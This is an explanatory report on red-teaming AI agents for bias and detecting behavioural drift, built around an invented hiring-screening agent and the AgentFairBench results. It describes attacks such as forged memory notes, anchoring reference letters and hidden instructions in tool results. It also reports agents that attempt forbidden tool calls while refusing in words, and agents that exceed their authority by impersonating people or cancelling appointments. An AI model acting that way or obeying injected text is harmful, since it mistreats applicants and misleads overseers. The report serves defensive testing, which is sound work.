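# Red-teaming AI agents for bias and measuring how their behaviour drifts between versions

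## Agents, bias attacks and drift

Red-teaming an AI agent for bias means trying to make it treat people unequally, or misjudge them in a predictable way, and recording how often the attempts succeed. Testers repeat the exercise because a new model, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can unintentionally alter the agent's decisions about people. The adversarial method comes from military and computer-security practice, and much of the experimental design comes from field studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers equivalent applications under different names.

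### What an agent is

An agent is a language model connected to tools, memory or other systems so that it can act as well as produce text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that it pursues its goals with little or no human oversight. Researchers apply the word to very different systems, so a result about one kind of agent may not hold for another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested models that had five tools for each subject area and no memory or planning module. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) deals with personal assistants that run on one user's computer and keep a file of notes between sessions.

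The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools, the memory and the control code that connects them. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety arises from how these parts interact and is not a fixed attribute of the model. If they are right, a tester has to run the whole agent.

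Suppose that a firm uses an agent to screen applicants for a bookkeeping job. (The firm, the agent and every figure about them are invented, here and wherever they return.) The system prompt asks for two years' experience and a valid professional certificate. One run goes like this:

- The control code places an application in the model's prompt, and the model reads it.
- The model writes a request, in an agreed format, to look up the certificate number in a professional register. The control code carries out the lookup and adds the result to the prompt.
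- The model writes a note to memory: certificate valid, fourteen-month gap in employment.
- The model calls a tool with one of two values, "advance" or "reject". The tool updates the firm's records and emails the applicant.

A tool call is only text, but it has consequences because the control code executes it, and in this firm nobody checks the decision first. Unequal treatment could enter at any of the four steps. For example, the agent might verify some applicants' certificates and accept others' without checking, or record an employment gap for one applicant but not the same gap for another.

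The memory note may also affect how the agent judges later applicants. In the assistants that *MEMORY Wins All* describes, stored notes enter the model's prompt along with the system prompt, so an old entry can influence a new answer even when the agent doesn't search for it. If the invented screening agent works the same way, a careless remark about employment gaps will be in the prompt when the model reads the next application.

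### Unequal treatment with and without an attacker

An agent can discriminate when nobody is attacking it. Ghosh and colleagues list, as one example of harm, a résumé-sorting agent that rejects people from a protected minority without any security breach. Baseline disparity is this kind of unequal treatment in ordinary use. Testers look for it with matched sets, which are copies of one case that differ only in a cue to the person's group, such as the name.

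"Bias attack" has no settled definition, and the literature uses it and similar terms for at least two kinds of attack. One produces unequal treatment of social groups and can be called an unequal-treatment attack. The other, a judgement attack, exploits a predictable error of judgement and may not involve social groups.

*CoBia* (2025) is a clear example of an unequal-treatment attack. It places a model partway through a made-up conversation that is already biased, then tests whether the model recovers or continues the bias. Across 11 models from nine organisations, the made-up conversations exposed more bias than three comparison methods did, and bias about national origin was stronger than bias about religion, race or sexual orientation. The attack requires control of the conversation history, so restricting that control would be one defence. This would not address baseline disparity,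 which occurs without an attacker.

Some experiments include both the bias agents already have and the bias an attacker adds. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports that agents in a social simulation already favoured whichever side they took to be their own. An attack then corrupted the agents' stored beliefs about identity, so that the norms which had favoured humans no longer took effect. The division between agents and humans differs from race or gender, but the design separates the two sources of bias.

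*FairMedQA* (2025) uses the term "adversarial attack" more broadly, applying it to changes in a patient's race, gender or socioeconomic status in a medical question that leave the clinical content alone. By the definitions above, testing whether such changes alter the answer measures baseline disparity. However, the method also words its descriptions to provoke a difference, which makes it closer to an attack.

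Judgement attacks draw on the psychology of decision-making. The standard example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards itself. *CogBias* (2026) illustrates this with a model that gives a higher estimate of how common a disease is when first asked whether the figure is more or less than 80% than when first given a low number. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight such errors across more than 2.8 million responses. It found every model susceptible to some degree, with average rates between 17.8% and 57.3%.

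Deference to authority works in a similar way. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models are swayed more by endorsements from sources with greater expertise, and warns that an attacker could use the most effective titles, such as "Chief Medical Officer", to manipulate a system. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) applies the idea to shopping and recruitment by adding marketing phrases, signs of popularity or false urgency to the options an agent is choosing between. It also counts hidden commands to the agent as a bias trigger. This stretches the term, because an agent that obeys a hidden command has been hijacked, whether or not its judgement is biased.

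Terms from human psychology should be used with some care here. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) cautions that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of the same underlying process. A tester doesn't need that evidence, because whether an attack works depends only on behaviour.

In the invented firm, the agent would show baseline disparity if it advanced an application under one name and rejected the identical application under another. An unequal-treatment attack might be a forged memory note claiming that graduates of a college attended mostly by one ethnic group tend to leave within a year. A judgement attack might be a reference letter that opens with "I would score this candidate 96 out of 100" and is signed by an official with a grand title. To test the forged note, the tester compares groups before and after the attack. To test the letter, the tester submits the same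 application with and without the opening line, and does not need to consider the applicant's group.

### Why grading answers is not enough

In most tests of bias in language models, the tester asks a question and scores the text of the reply. An agent's actions can be inconsistent with its replies, though the evidence for this is stronger in some areas than in others.

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared what six models stated about social groups with what the same models did in simulated decisions. They told a model that somebody had evacuated ahead of a flood and asked for that person's most likely gender, with "unknown" among the options. In the simulation, the model wrote 100 characters for each gender and then decided, as each character, whether to leave or stay. The newer models showed little bias when asked directly, but the simulated decisions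 differed between groups in nearly every scenario, and more so in the more advanced models. These findings are of limited use for hiring because the models played members of the groups, whereas a screening agent judges them, and because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old.

The difference between what models say and what they do is clearest in studies of harmful requests, which are a separate subject from bias. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six leading models tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and employment, then asked for things the models ought to refuse. All six sometimes attempted the forbidden tool call and then refused in their closing message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt contained explicit safety instructions. Gupta and colleagues gave five smaller models each request as plain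 chat, with tools available, and with both tools and wording that pressed the model to comply. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the matching run with tools and no added pressure. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, because the prompts for the tool runs named specific tools.

Training can narrow the gap between what a model writes and what it does. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals and found that in three cases the restraint carried over to tool calls without harming ordinary use. After the same kind of training, other models also refused to call tools for harmless requests. Teaching a model to write appropriate responses therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act appropriately.

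There is little direct evidence on bias itself. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that even-handed text can hide unequal actions, but the effect did not appear as predicted in the four models tested. Each test was a single call to a model and no tools ran, so the question remains open for agents that do more. Either way, a fair-minded essay from a model on the merits of diverse hiring is no substitute for checking its decisions, because the decisions are what applicants to the invented firm receive.

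### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes the purpose as trying out a plan against a simulated opponent. The method later spread to business competition and computer security.

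Red-teaming came to language models from the military and security professions. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) highlights two papers from 2022. Perez and colleagues showed that language models could themselves write test cases that bring out harmful behaviour, and Ganguli and colleagues examined red-teaming at scale. The idea was still obscure outside the military and security professions when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

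In security, red-teaming means probing for a way in. For generative AI, it increasingly includes provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes. The target has also widened to complete systems, which for an agent means the scaffold as well as the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, describes the aim as imitating real attacks on such systems. One successful attack proves that a failure can happen, but an unsuccessful search proves much less. How much it proves depends on its coverage, the part of the possible inputs, attackers, behaviours and conditions that the test sampled.

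### Iteration and drift

An iteration is any new state of the agent, whether or not it has a version number. The most obvious change is to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. An operator who replaces the model with a smaller one to save money has reason to retest the agent, because *The Bias is in the Details* reports that susceptibility to errors of judgement was up to 39.5% lower in models above 32 billion parameters.

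Weights can also change without the operator's knowledge. A firm that rents a hosted model doesn't hold its weights, and the provider may update them, or the software around them, without changing the model's name. Morla and colleagues tested three hosted models and one that they ran on their own machine. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the local model's file, and that model is the only one of the four that an outsider could reproduce exactly.

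Changes to the scaffold can matter as much as a new model. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each model under three system prompts that differed only in a short passage at the end. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. The same edit can also affect models very differently. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call fell from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B.

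Many models have a reasoning setting that controls how much working they produce before answering. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in simulated price negotiations, so turning the setting down could plausibly weaken an agent's resistance to an anchor. Changes to tools can also affect an agent. If the register in the invented example began to return a photograph with each certificate, the agent would have a new cue to the applicant's group, even though nobody at the firm had changed the agent. Memory changes with every run, so by its five-hundredth applicant the agent is using notes it did not have at the start.

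Bias and drift are harder to measure because an unchanged agent often behaves differently from one run to the next. A language model builds its output piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Once two runs differ by a word, everything after that word can differ too. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are picked, and at zero the software always picks the likeliest one. Even then, a hosted model's output may vary, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally likely pieces ranks first. An agent's behaviour can vary even more, because a slightly different search query can bring back a different page, which leads to a different note and perhaps a different decision. Ghosh and colleagues list this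 unpredictability as one reason agent failures are hard to reproduce and trace.

A tester therefore needs replicates, which are identical inputs submitted again to the same system. The difference between replicates is the noise floor, and drift is a change in behaviour between iterations that exceeds it. Suppose the invented firm runs a null test, which compares an unchanged system with itself. It runs 100 applications twice through the same agent, resetting the agent's memory each time, and 6 decisions differ. The firm then rewrites the system prompt and runs the applications again. If 7 decisions differ from those of the first run, the firm has no good reason to blame the new prompt. If 30 differ, the agent has very probably drifted, and the firm still has to find out whether the change made it fairer or less fair.

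## Writing down what counts as a failure and what the attacker may do

The invented firm must define "fair" before it can tell whether a new system prompt has made its agent fairer. Before the first run, a tester therefore needs a written specification of which outcomes count as failures, what the attacker wants and what the attacker may do. A tester who writes it afterwards can pick whichever definition the agent satisfies.

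### The three-part threat model

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published red-teaming studies skip this step, going straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to a set of prompts and a list of success rates. They propose a threat model made up of success criteria, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They developed it for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) but expect it to suit other tests, including those for stereotyping.

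In their notation, the success criteria are a function *s* that takes a request and the system's response, and returns 1 if the response is the unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. The function represents the correct verdict, such as the one an expert would reach by properly applying a company's policy. The judge in an actual test only approximates this function, and its mistakes can distort the attack success rate.

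To test an agent for bias, the function has to treat the whole run as the response, including tool calls, memory notes and emails. It has to score matched sets of runs as well as single runs, because you can't tell from one rejection letter whether the same application would have succeeded under another name.

A criterion can be precise and still be bad, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A more realistic error is to collect test requests that don't match the criterion. The researchers judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts that an earlier study had used to represent forbidden political activity. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Tests for bias are especially prone to this problem because people disagree about what counts as stereotyping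 or unfair treatment.

For the invented screening agent, the specification might look like this:

- Success criteria: an attack succeeds if the agent advances somebody who lacks two years' experience or a valid certificate, or rejects somebody who has both. It also succeeds if copies of an application that differ only in the name receive different decisions more often than identical copies do.
- Goals: 60% of attacks aim to advance an unqualified applicant, 20% to get a rival rejected, and 20% to make the agent treat one ethnic group worse. A quarter of the applications are borderline, with experience that is part-time or hard to verify.
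- Conditions: the attacker is an applicant who writes one application and one reference letter, cannot read the system prompt, and learns only the final decision. Each attacker gets three attempts, and one success is enough. The firm resets the agent's memory after scoring each attack, so a planted note can affect the other applications in that test but no later test.

The mix of goals and cases affects the result as much as the agent does. Suppose an attack on the invented agent works on 30% of borderline applications and 2% of clear-cut ones. If half the test set is borderline, the success rate is 16%. If only a tenth is borderline, the rate is 4.8%, although the agent and the attack are the same.

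### Three definitions of fairness that conflict

A selection process can be fair in several senses. It can give the same decision to people who differ only in their group, select similar shares of each group, or make mistakes at similar rates in each group. These criteria can conflict even when nobody is behaving badly.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the invented firm. Of these, 60 in group A and 40 in group B could do the job. The table compares three ways of deciding, with all figures invented.

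| Process | Same decision for matched people? | Share selected (A, B) | Capable applicants rejected (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance everyone who could do the job | Yes | 60%, 40% | 0%, 0% |
| Advance exactly 50 from each group, the most capable first | No | 50%, 50% | 17%, 0% |
| Advance everyone who could do the job, except people with a long employment gap | Yes | 54%, 28% | 10%, 30% |

The first process makes no mistakes and ignores group membership, but it selects the groups at different rates. The second equalises the rates by rejecting ten capable people in group A and advancing ten people in group B who could not do the job. Some of those ten from group B would have been rejected if they had submitted the same documents as members of group A.

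In the third process, 6 of the 60 capable people in group A and 12 of the 40 in group B are assumed to have a long employment gap. Testing with a matched set that varies only the name would reveal no problem, because the agent applies the same rule to every name. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) describes a comparable rule that the US Supreme Court considered in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The employer required a high-school diploma or passes in aptitude tests for its best-paid departments, and white employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to qualify.

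Some of the conflict is arithmetical. Let *b* be the share of a group that could do the job, *T* the share of capable applicants the agent advances, and *F* the share of incapable applicants it advances. The group's selection rate is *bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*. If the agent has the same *T* and *F* for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*b*A − *b*B)(*T* − *F*). The difference disappears only if the groups contain equal shares of capable people, or if the agent advances capable and incapable people equally often, which would make its decisions useless. With *T* at 90% and *F* at 20%, the invented firm would select 62% of group A and 48% of group B. Published impossibility results prove conflicts of this general kind, and Morla and colleagues accept that those results apply to their benchmark.

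The tester has to choose a criterion because a failure under one may be a success under another, and the agent's developers need to know which failures to fix. The choice also depends on the available data. Comparing matched decisions requires only altered copies of applications. Selection rates mean little without a realistic pool of applicants. To measure error rates, the tester must know who could really do the job, and an employer seldom knows this about the people it rejected. A tester who writes fictional applications can at least score them against the stated requirements.

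For adversarial tests, matched decisions are usually the best main criterion, because a difference beyond the noise floor comes from the cue rather than the applicants' qualifications. A tester who used only matched decisions would miss the employment-gap rule, so the specification should also require selection rates from a realistic pool and define what happens if the two measures disagree.

### Harm that the final decision does not show

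An agent can reach the same decision about everyone and still treat people unequally, for example by asking some groups for more evidence, which is a procedural harm. Morla and colleagues measure this by letting a model request one more piece of information before it decides and comparing how often it does so for each group. Their benchmark runs no tools, so it measures how often the model asks for evidence but not what effect the answer would have.

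If the invented agent checked 90% of certificates under one set of names and 60% under another, the first group would wait longer and face a greater risk from errors in the register, even if the agent eventually advanced everyone. An extra request can also help an applicant, since asking for a missing document may prevent a rejection. The specification therefore has to define which requests count as harmful.

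Decisions can also differ in degree. In the lending part of the same benchmark, the model approves or refuses a loan and also assigns it to one of five interest-rate tiers, because an approved applicant still loses money in a worse tier. A hiring equivalent would be a quality score that affects who gets the first interview.

Other failures are unrelated to social groups. Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that contacts suppliers and impersonates a human without permission, and another that cancels a doctor's appointment after a request to plan the day efficiently. Both agents exceed the authority the user meant to give them, which can also happen during long tasks without an attack.

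To score such failures, the tester needs a written list of what the agent may and may not do. The hypothetical agent may look up the applicant's certificate, write a note, record a decision and email the applicant. It may not search for the applicant on social media or contact a former employer. If it did either only for applicants with foreign-sounding names, the tester would record both an unauthorised action and unequal treatment.

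### What each attacker controls

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the agent. The invented firm could face at least four kinds of attacker, who differ in what they can see and change.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can see | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | One application and its attachments | The decision email | A reference letter that opens with a suggested score of 96 |
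| User, such as a recruiter at the firm | Requests to the agent | The agent's replies and some records | Repeated remarks that graduates of one college never stay |
| Compromised data source | Content that a tool returns | Lookup requests | A register entry with a hidden instruction to reject the holder |
| Insider | System prompt, tools or memory | Almost everything | A new line that tells the agent to prefer "cultural fit" |

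Applicants are the attackers a hiring firm meets most often, and they have the least access. They usually want to advance and have little reason to make the agent discriminate against a whole group. For an unequal-treatment attack, a recruiter, an insider or someone who controls a data source is a more plausible attacker.

These boundaries can shift during an attack. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of attacks by the company's red team on deployed agents. The most reliable way to compromise an agent was to hide instructions in outside content. A single successful injection could also plant an entry in the agent's memory that affected later sessions. An applicant who controls one document may therefore be able to influence decisions about other people.

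The red team also found that it could often learn how an agent worked by asking the agent. Testers who assume the system prompt will stay secret may therefore underestimate the attacker. A more cautious tester would run the applicant's attacks twice, once without knowledge of the prompt and once with a copy, and report the results separately.

If an insider adds an instruction to reject members of a particular group and the agent obeys, the main weakness may be that one employee could change the prompt without review. The "cultural fit" line tests the agent more directly, because it contains no explicit order to discriminate. Combining that line's success rate with the applicant's would produce a figure that describes neither the insider nor the applicant.

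### Using failure taxonomies as checklists

Taxonomies of agent failures help testers to notice attacks that they would not have thought of. Microsoft published its first version in April 2025 and added seven categories in June 2026:

- compromise of the components an agent depends on, such as plug-ins and prompt templates;
- hijacking of the agent's goal;
- false claims of identity or permission between agents;
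- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen;
- contamination of the session with misleading material;
- abuse of plug-ins and of the protocol that connects agents to tools;
- disclosure of how the agent works.

Session contamination is the most relevant to the invented firm. An attacker introduces material early in a session that distorts the agent's later reasoning, and no single step looks suspicious enough to trigger a safety control. For example, a remark about one college in the first application of the day could distort how the agent judges later applications. A tester who submits each application in a fresh session would miss this effect.

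The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a guide to red-teaming agents in August 2025. According to the summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, the guide has twelve categories, each with test requirements and practical steps. They include poisoning of the agent's knowledge or memory, manipulation of its goals, failures of human checking, and actions that investigators cannot trace. The guide leaves threat modelling to a companion framework called MAESTRO, so a tester who relies on the guide still has to write the specification. The tester also has to define success before using one suggested measure, the percentage of attempts that succeed.

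Neither Microsoft's seven new categories nor the guide's twelve include one for discrimination. The lists cover ways of gaining control of an agent in much more detail than unequal effects on the people it judges, so a team could work through every category without ever submitting a matched set.

A tester can fill this gap by asking whether each category of failure would affect some groups more than others. For human checking, the invented firm could compare how often the agent refers borderline applicants from each group to a recruiter. For traceability, it could check whether the logs show which documents the agent consulted before each rejection. Without that record, nobody could later show that the agent had verified one group's certificates and ignored another's.

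### What the law requires

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which requires proof of intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. As Paretti explains, once a claimant shows disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative without the adverse effect.

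The usual measure of disparate impact is the four-fifths rule. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency for employment discrimination, sets it out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcers generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the invented table, the process that makes no mistakes selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 67%, which is below the 80% threshold.

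The rule is only a guide. Smaller gaps can count if they are significant both statistically and in practice, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. If ten people from each group applied and the invented firm advanced five from the first group and three from the second, the ratio would be 60%, but one more success in the second group would raise it to 80%. The guidelines also bear on the choice between versions of an agent, because an employer with two procedures that serve it about equally well should use the one with less adverse impact.

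Federal agencies are withdrawing the guidelines. The Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that they were unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. A Labor Department rule rescinds the related regulations for federal contractors (Federal Register, 2026). National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of its own version, projected to take effect in January 2027. Existing obligations generally remain until such a rule takes effect.

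If the guidelines were withdrawn, private claimants could still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, although federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing such cases. Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois prohibits AI with a discriminatory effect in employment. An employer that drops selection-rate tests because the four-fifths rule is disappearing would therefore be taking a legal risk.

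Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it for bias within the year before use, publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, allow for human oversight and make the systems resistant to manipulation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to recruitment systems.

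A required bias audit and an adversarial test measure different things. The New York audit compares outcomes across groups and needs no attacker. The EU duty to resist manipulation is closer to red-teaming, though the Act does not require a red-team exercise for hiring systems. Suppose an audit of the invented firm's past decisions finds a selection ratio of 95%, and a red team then plants one forged memory note that lowers the ratio to 50%. The audit result would still be correct for the period it covered, but one document could bias the firm's agent against a group of applicants.

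## Testing whether the agent treats like people alike

A tester measures the agent's baseline disparity before attacking it, because otherwise nobody can tell how much bias the attack added. Suppose the invented screening agent advances 48% of one group and 40% of another after reading a forged memory note. The note added only one percentage point if the gap was already seven points, but all eight if there was no gap before. To measure the baseline, the tester uses a method that researchers developed for studying human employers.

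### From résumé experiments to matched sets

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a field experiment on the US labour market. Morla and colleagues recount that the economists signalled race and gender with first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing names much more common in one racial group than in the other.

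An employer who receives several near-identical applications may become suspicious. An agent that keeps no memory between runs can't compare one application with the last, so a tester can include as many near-identical applications in each matched set as the budget allows.

The tester begins with a case that gives no hint of the applicant's group. Morla and colleagues prepared 48 such cases for AgentFairBench, each with 40 to 75 words of body text and no name, pronoun, age, location or revealing school. They screened the texts with a program and checked everything it flagged by hand. If an applicant is obviously qualified, the agent will advance every copy of the application and the comparison will show nothing, so they made borderline cases the largest share. Claude Haiku, one of the models they tested, advanced 99.3% of the clearly qualified applicants, 50.7% of the borderline ones and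 0.2% of the clearly unqualified ones.

The tester then copies the case and changes one cue, such as a name. A single name may have associations of its own, so it is safer to use several for each group. AgentFairBench has 30 names, five per group, and each surname appears with both a male and a female first name.

Each copy then goes to the agent in a separate run, because an agent that saw the copies together might notice that only the name differed. The hypothetical firm would also have to reset its agent's memory between copies.

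Finally, the tester resubmits every copy unchanged to measure the noise floor. When Morla and colleagues sent Haiku identical inputs, it returned the same score only 34.8% of the time, and its scores moved by 3.45 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran on their own machine at temperature zero, repeated its score 97.3% of the time. A three-point gap between two names would therefore be unremarkable in Haiku's scores but unusual in Llama's.

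### Four measures of unequal treatment

AgentFairBench uses four measures, each of which can miss something.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | The share of matched sets in which two groups receive different decisions | Which group gained |
| Score spread | The highest score minus the lowest in each matched set, averaged over all sets | Whether the same group is always lowest |
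| Action-rate difference | The highest group's rate of favourable decisions minus the lowest group's | Flips in opposite directions, which cancel out |
| Information-request difference | The highest group's rate of requests for more evidence minus the lowest group's | Whether a request helps or harms the applicant |

Suppose the invented firm submits 100 applications twice, once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B. The agent advances 40 applications under both names and rejects 49 under both. It advances eight only under the group A name and three only under the group B name, so the pairwise flip rate is 11%. The agent advances 48% of the group A copies and 43% of the group B copies, an action-rate difference of five percentage points. If the 11 flips had split six to five, the flip rate would be the same but the action-rate difference would be one point.

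Both figures are hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is how often decisions change when nothing else does. In the firm's null test, 6 of 100 decisions changed this way, so roughly half of the 11 flips could be noise.

The flip rate also misses differences in score. If the agent scores the same application 88 under one name and 81 under another but advances both copies, the flip rate will be zero.

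### What AgentFairBench tested

The benchmark covers three kinds of decision. In 24 hiring cases, the model decides whether to advance an applicant and gives a score from 0 to 100. In 12 lending cases, it approves or refuses a loan and assigns an interest-rate tier. In 12 medical triage cases, it decides whether to escalate a patient and assigns one of five urgency levels. Each case appears under names associated with six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women.

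Morla and colleagues varied the instructions as well as the names. The model had to do one of the following:

- decide directly;
- reason step by step before deciding;
- simulate a panel of an advocate and a sceptic who reach a consensus;
- say whether it would request one more piece of information, then decide anyway;
- apply the stated criteria uniformly and decide.

The last instruction is a control. It is about as long as the step-by-step instruction but doesn't ask for reasoning, so it shows whether a longer prompt alone changes the results.

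Each of these conditions is a single model call with no system prompt, memory or working tools, so none of them involves a working agent. Even the panel exists only inside one reply. The reply format includes a decision and a score but no reasoning, so nobody can check how much the model deliberated. The results describe how a model judges short profiles, which is only one part of the invented screening agent's job.

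The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and from Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and Llama handled all three kinds of decision, while the results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring.

To check the scoring program, they also ran two simulated models through it. One subtracted 25 points from every applicant with a Black woman's name, and the program had to detect the difference. The other ignored names, and the program had to report no disparity. Without this check, a tester who finds no disparity can't tell whether the agent is fair or the scoring program is broken.

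### Comparing six groups with the right amount of noise

An early draft of the AgentFairBench paper reported substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake. The draft divided the spread of scores across six groups by the average difference between two identical runs. The result, about 2.4, looked like far more than noise.

The gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is usually larger than the gap between two. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1.

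If the noise is Gaussian, the gap between the highest and lowest of six equally treated groups is on average 2.25 times the difference between two replicates. So if two identical runs of the invented agent differ by 2 points on average, six groups treated equally will show a gap of about 4.5 points. The multiplier is 1.5 for three groups and 2.73 for ten. This effect accounts for nearly all of the draft's 2.4.

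Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose an agent advances each copy of an application at random with probability *p*. Two copies receive different decisions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and six copies receive a mix of decisions with probability 1 − *p*⁶ − (1 − *p*)⁶. If *p* is 10%, those figures are 18% and 47%. A tester who counted every mixed set of six as a flip, then compared the total with a noise floor from pairs, would wrongly find bias in this agent.

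The remedy is to compare the spread in scores among the six groups with the spread that noise alone would produce among six groups. Morla and colleagues estimated that noise from replicates, separately for each application because some applications produce much more variable scores than others. If the ratio of the observed spread to the noise spread is 1, the groups differ about as much as noise would predict.

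Of 40 combinations of model, decision type and instructions, 32 appeared to exceed the noise floor before the correction and 10 did afterwards. The researchers attribute those ten to models that repeated themselves almost exactly, which leaves hardly any noise to divide by and makes the ratio unreliable.

The main analysis used 34 combinations, of which 23 had a stable noise floor. The median ratio among the 23 was 0.88. In two combinations, both from Llama, the groups clearly differed by more than expected from noise, but no group was consistently favoured.

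### Shuffling the group labels

A small bias may not show up in the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If noise moves every score by several points, a two-point penalty for one group will barely widen that gap. The penalty is easier to see in each group's average score over many applications, because the noise tends to average out and the penalty does not.

Morla and colleagues looked for such penalties with a randomisation test. Each application has six scores, one for each group. If names make no difference, any of the six scores could equally well have gone to any group. The test therefore shuffles the group labels within each application's six scores, recalculates the average score for each group, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. It repeats this 10,000 times. A real gap that is larger than almost all the shuffled ones is hard to explain by chance.

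The result is a *p*-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if names had no effect. The tester calculates it by counting the shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. If 30 of 10,000 shuffles did so, the *p*-value would be 31 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.3%.

Scores have to be shuffled only within matched sets. Strong applicants score far higher than weak ones whatever their names, so mixing their scores would hide any effect of the name. The test also has to use group averages. Shuffling six scores doesn't change the gap between the highest and lowest, so a test based on that gap would return a *p*-value of 100% even for a severely biased model.

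Running many tests creates false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, one fair comparison in 20 will look biased. Across 34 independent fair comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 83%. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the reported findings on average. It requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. With 34 tests, a result that was the only finding would need a *p*-value below about 0.15%.

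### A small effect in hiring

Four of the 34 combinations passed, all in hiring. They were Sonnet and Llama when deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable when simulating a panel. In all four, applications with white men's names had the lowest average score.

The effect was small. The highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the group effects, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between identical calls.

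Even so, a difference of this size can affect decisions. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of applications with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these two rates, 77%, was the only one of the 34 below the four-fifths threshold. Each group had 48 decisions, so the gap was seven decisions.

The finding is provisional for several reasons. Morla and colleagues changed their rule for which results count as separate tests after noticing that some used overlapping data. Other defensible rules would have left three or six significant results instead of four. Haiku, the model with the most data, produced no significant result. White men were lowest in one of its two results closest to significance, and Black men were lowest in the other.

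The shuffling test shows that the groups differ but doesn't identify the group responsible, so claims about the direction of the difference also need care. The researchers checked the direction by dividing the hiring cases into the original 12 and 12 added later. White men's names came last in both halves, which would happen by chance one time in 36. But the researchers had not singled out that group in advance, so the relevant figure is one in six, the chance that whichever group came last in the first half would come last again in the second.

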